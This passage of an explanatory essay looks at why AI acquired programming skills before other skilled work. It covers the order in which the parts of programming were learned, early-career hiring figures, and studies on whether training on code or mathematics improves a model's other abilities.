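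Expertise is the weakest of the four explanations for when AI acquires a skill. AI researchers know AI research better than any other subject, yet AI has been slower to learn it than ordinary programming. Expertise may matter more from now on. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is largely digital, it has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals. A company also has detailed records of its own researchers' work, which no outsider can match. In biology, by comparison, a model may have to rely on slower and noisier results from the real world.

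Six skills are too few to estimate how much each of the four causes contributes. But for all the early skills, a failed attempt does almost no harm. A model can write a thousand wrong programs, proofs or essays overnight and waste only some computing time.

Programming's lead may also come partly from how people measure AI. METR tests AI on software tasks partly because AI developers focus on software and partly because METR's staff are software engineers. Rein agrees that it is basically legitimate to object that this focus overestimates AI systems in general. He replies that if the training methods are general, companies can apply them to other skills later, and the recent gains in freelance work are some evidence that they can.

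### The parts of programming

AI acquired the skills that make up programming at different times. Writing short pieces of code on request came first, with Codex in 2021. Debugging came next, as the SWE-bench scores showed, but AI still can't do some research debugging. An ordinary bug makes a test fail within seconds, whereas a bug in a training run may only make the model slightly worse, and finding that out can take hours on expensive chips.

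Design is harder to place in the order. Machines have found methods that people had missed for decades when programs could be scored, as in AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication. They have done less well at writing code that other people can understand and extend, as the maintainers' reviews in METR's study showed. A test can't measure whether a change will still seem sensible after three years of further changes.

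Choosing what to build comes last so far, going by tests of research judgment at Anthropic and METR. The order follows how long it takes to learn whether one was right: seconds for a short function, hours for a training bug, and years for a product or a line of research. It also resembles Frey and Osborne's division between programmers and developers, though their figure for developers was far too low.

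Hiring may already show the same division, since beginners do much of the routine writing and fixing of code. At 15 leading technology companies, people with a year's experience or less made up 15% of new hires in 2019 and 2023, but about 7% by late 2025. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel expected the share to stay low until 2040. This is weak evidence about programming, because some panellists attributed the low share to AI and others to the wider economy, and the figures cover all jobs at these companies.

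The argument that programming is AI-complete best fits the later parts of programming, such as deciding what software a hospital needs, which requires understanding hospitals. Writing code also depends on knowledge of the world, but broad, shallow knowledge was enough, and language models acquired that first. GPT-3 could already write passable essays when it scored zero on the problems that OpenAI later used to test Codex. Programming did come early compared with most skilled work, but the machine some people once imagined, a brilliant programmer that knew nothing else, has not appeared.

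### Whether learning to code improves other skills

One skill can help a model with others in two ways. Practising it may improve the model's general abilities, or the model may use it as a tool.

Researchers have tested the first by training models with and without code. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on different mixtures of text and code. Compared with text alone, the best mixtures raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%, while programming scores rose twelvefold. The percentages are relative, so an 8.2% gain would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

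Jackson Petty, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen found more mixed results the same year, in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* More code improved arithmetic and tasks with a strict output format, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula, but it could make models worse at tasks involving grammar or real-world knowledge. In one set-up, they kept the total amount of training data fixed, so adding code meant removing prose, which would explain some of the loss.

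Skill also transfers from mathematics to programming. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised two models' scores on a programming test by about six percentage points. This suggests that the transfer comes more from a shared ability to reason carefully through many steps, which either subject can train, than from anything special about code. All these models were small by current standards, and nobody outside the companies that build the leading models knows how large the effect is in those. On this evidence, learning to program makes a model somewhat better at reasoning, but not nearly enough to give it the other skills of a professional.

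Programming is far more useful as a tool. A model that makes mistakes when it multiplies long numbers can write one line of code and get the right answer every time. It can analyse a million rows of data that it could never read, or draw a building by writing a script for design software. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof checker, so an AI system that writes proofs in it is already programming. Programming helps most with work that consists of files and calculations, and least with physical work such as pulling cable through a wall.
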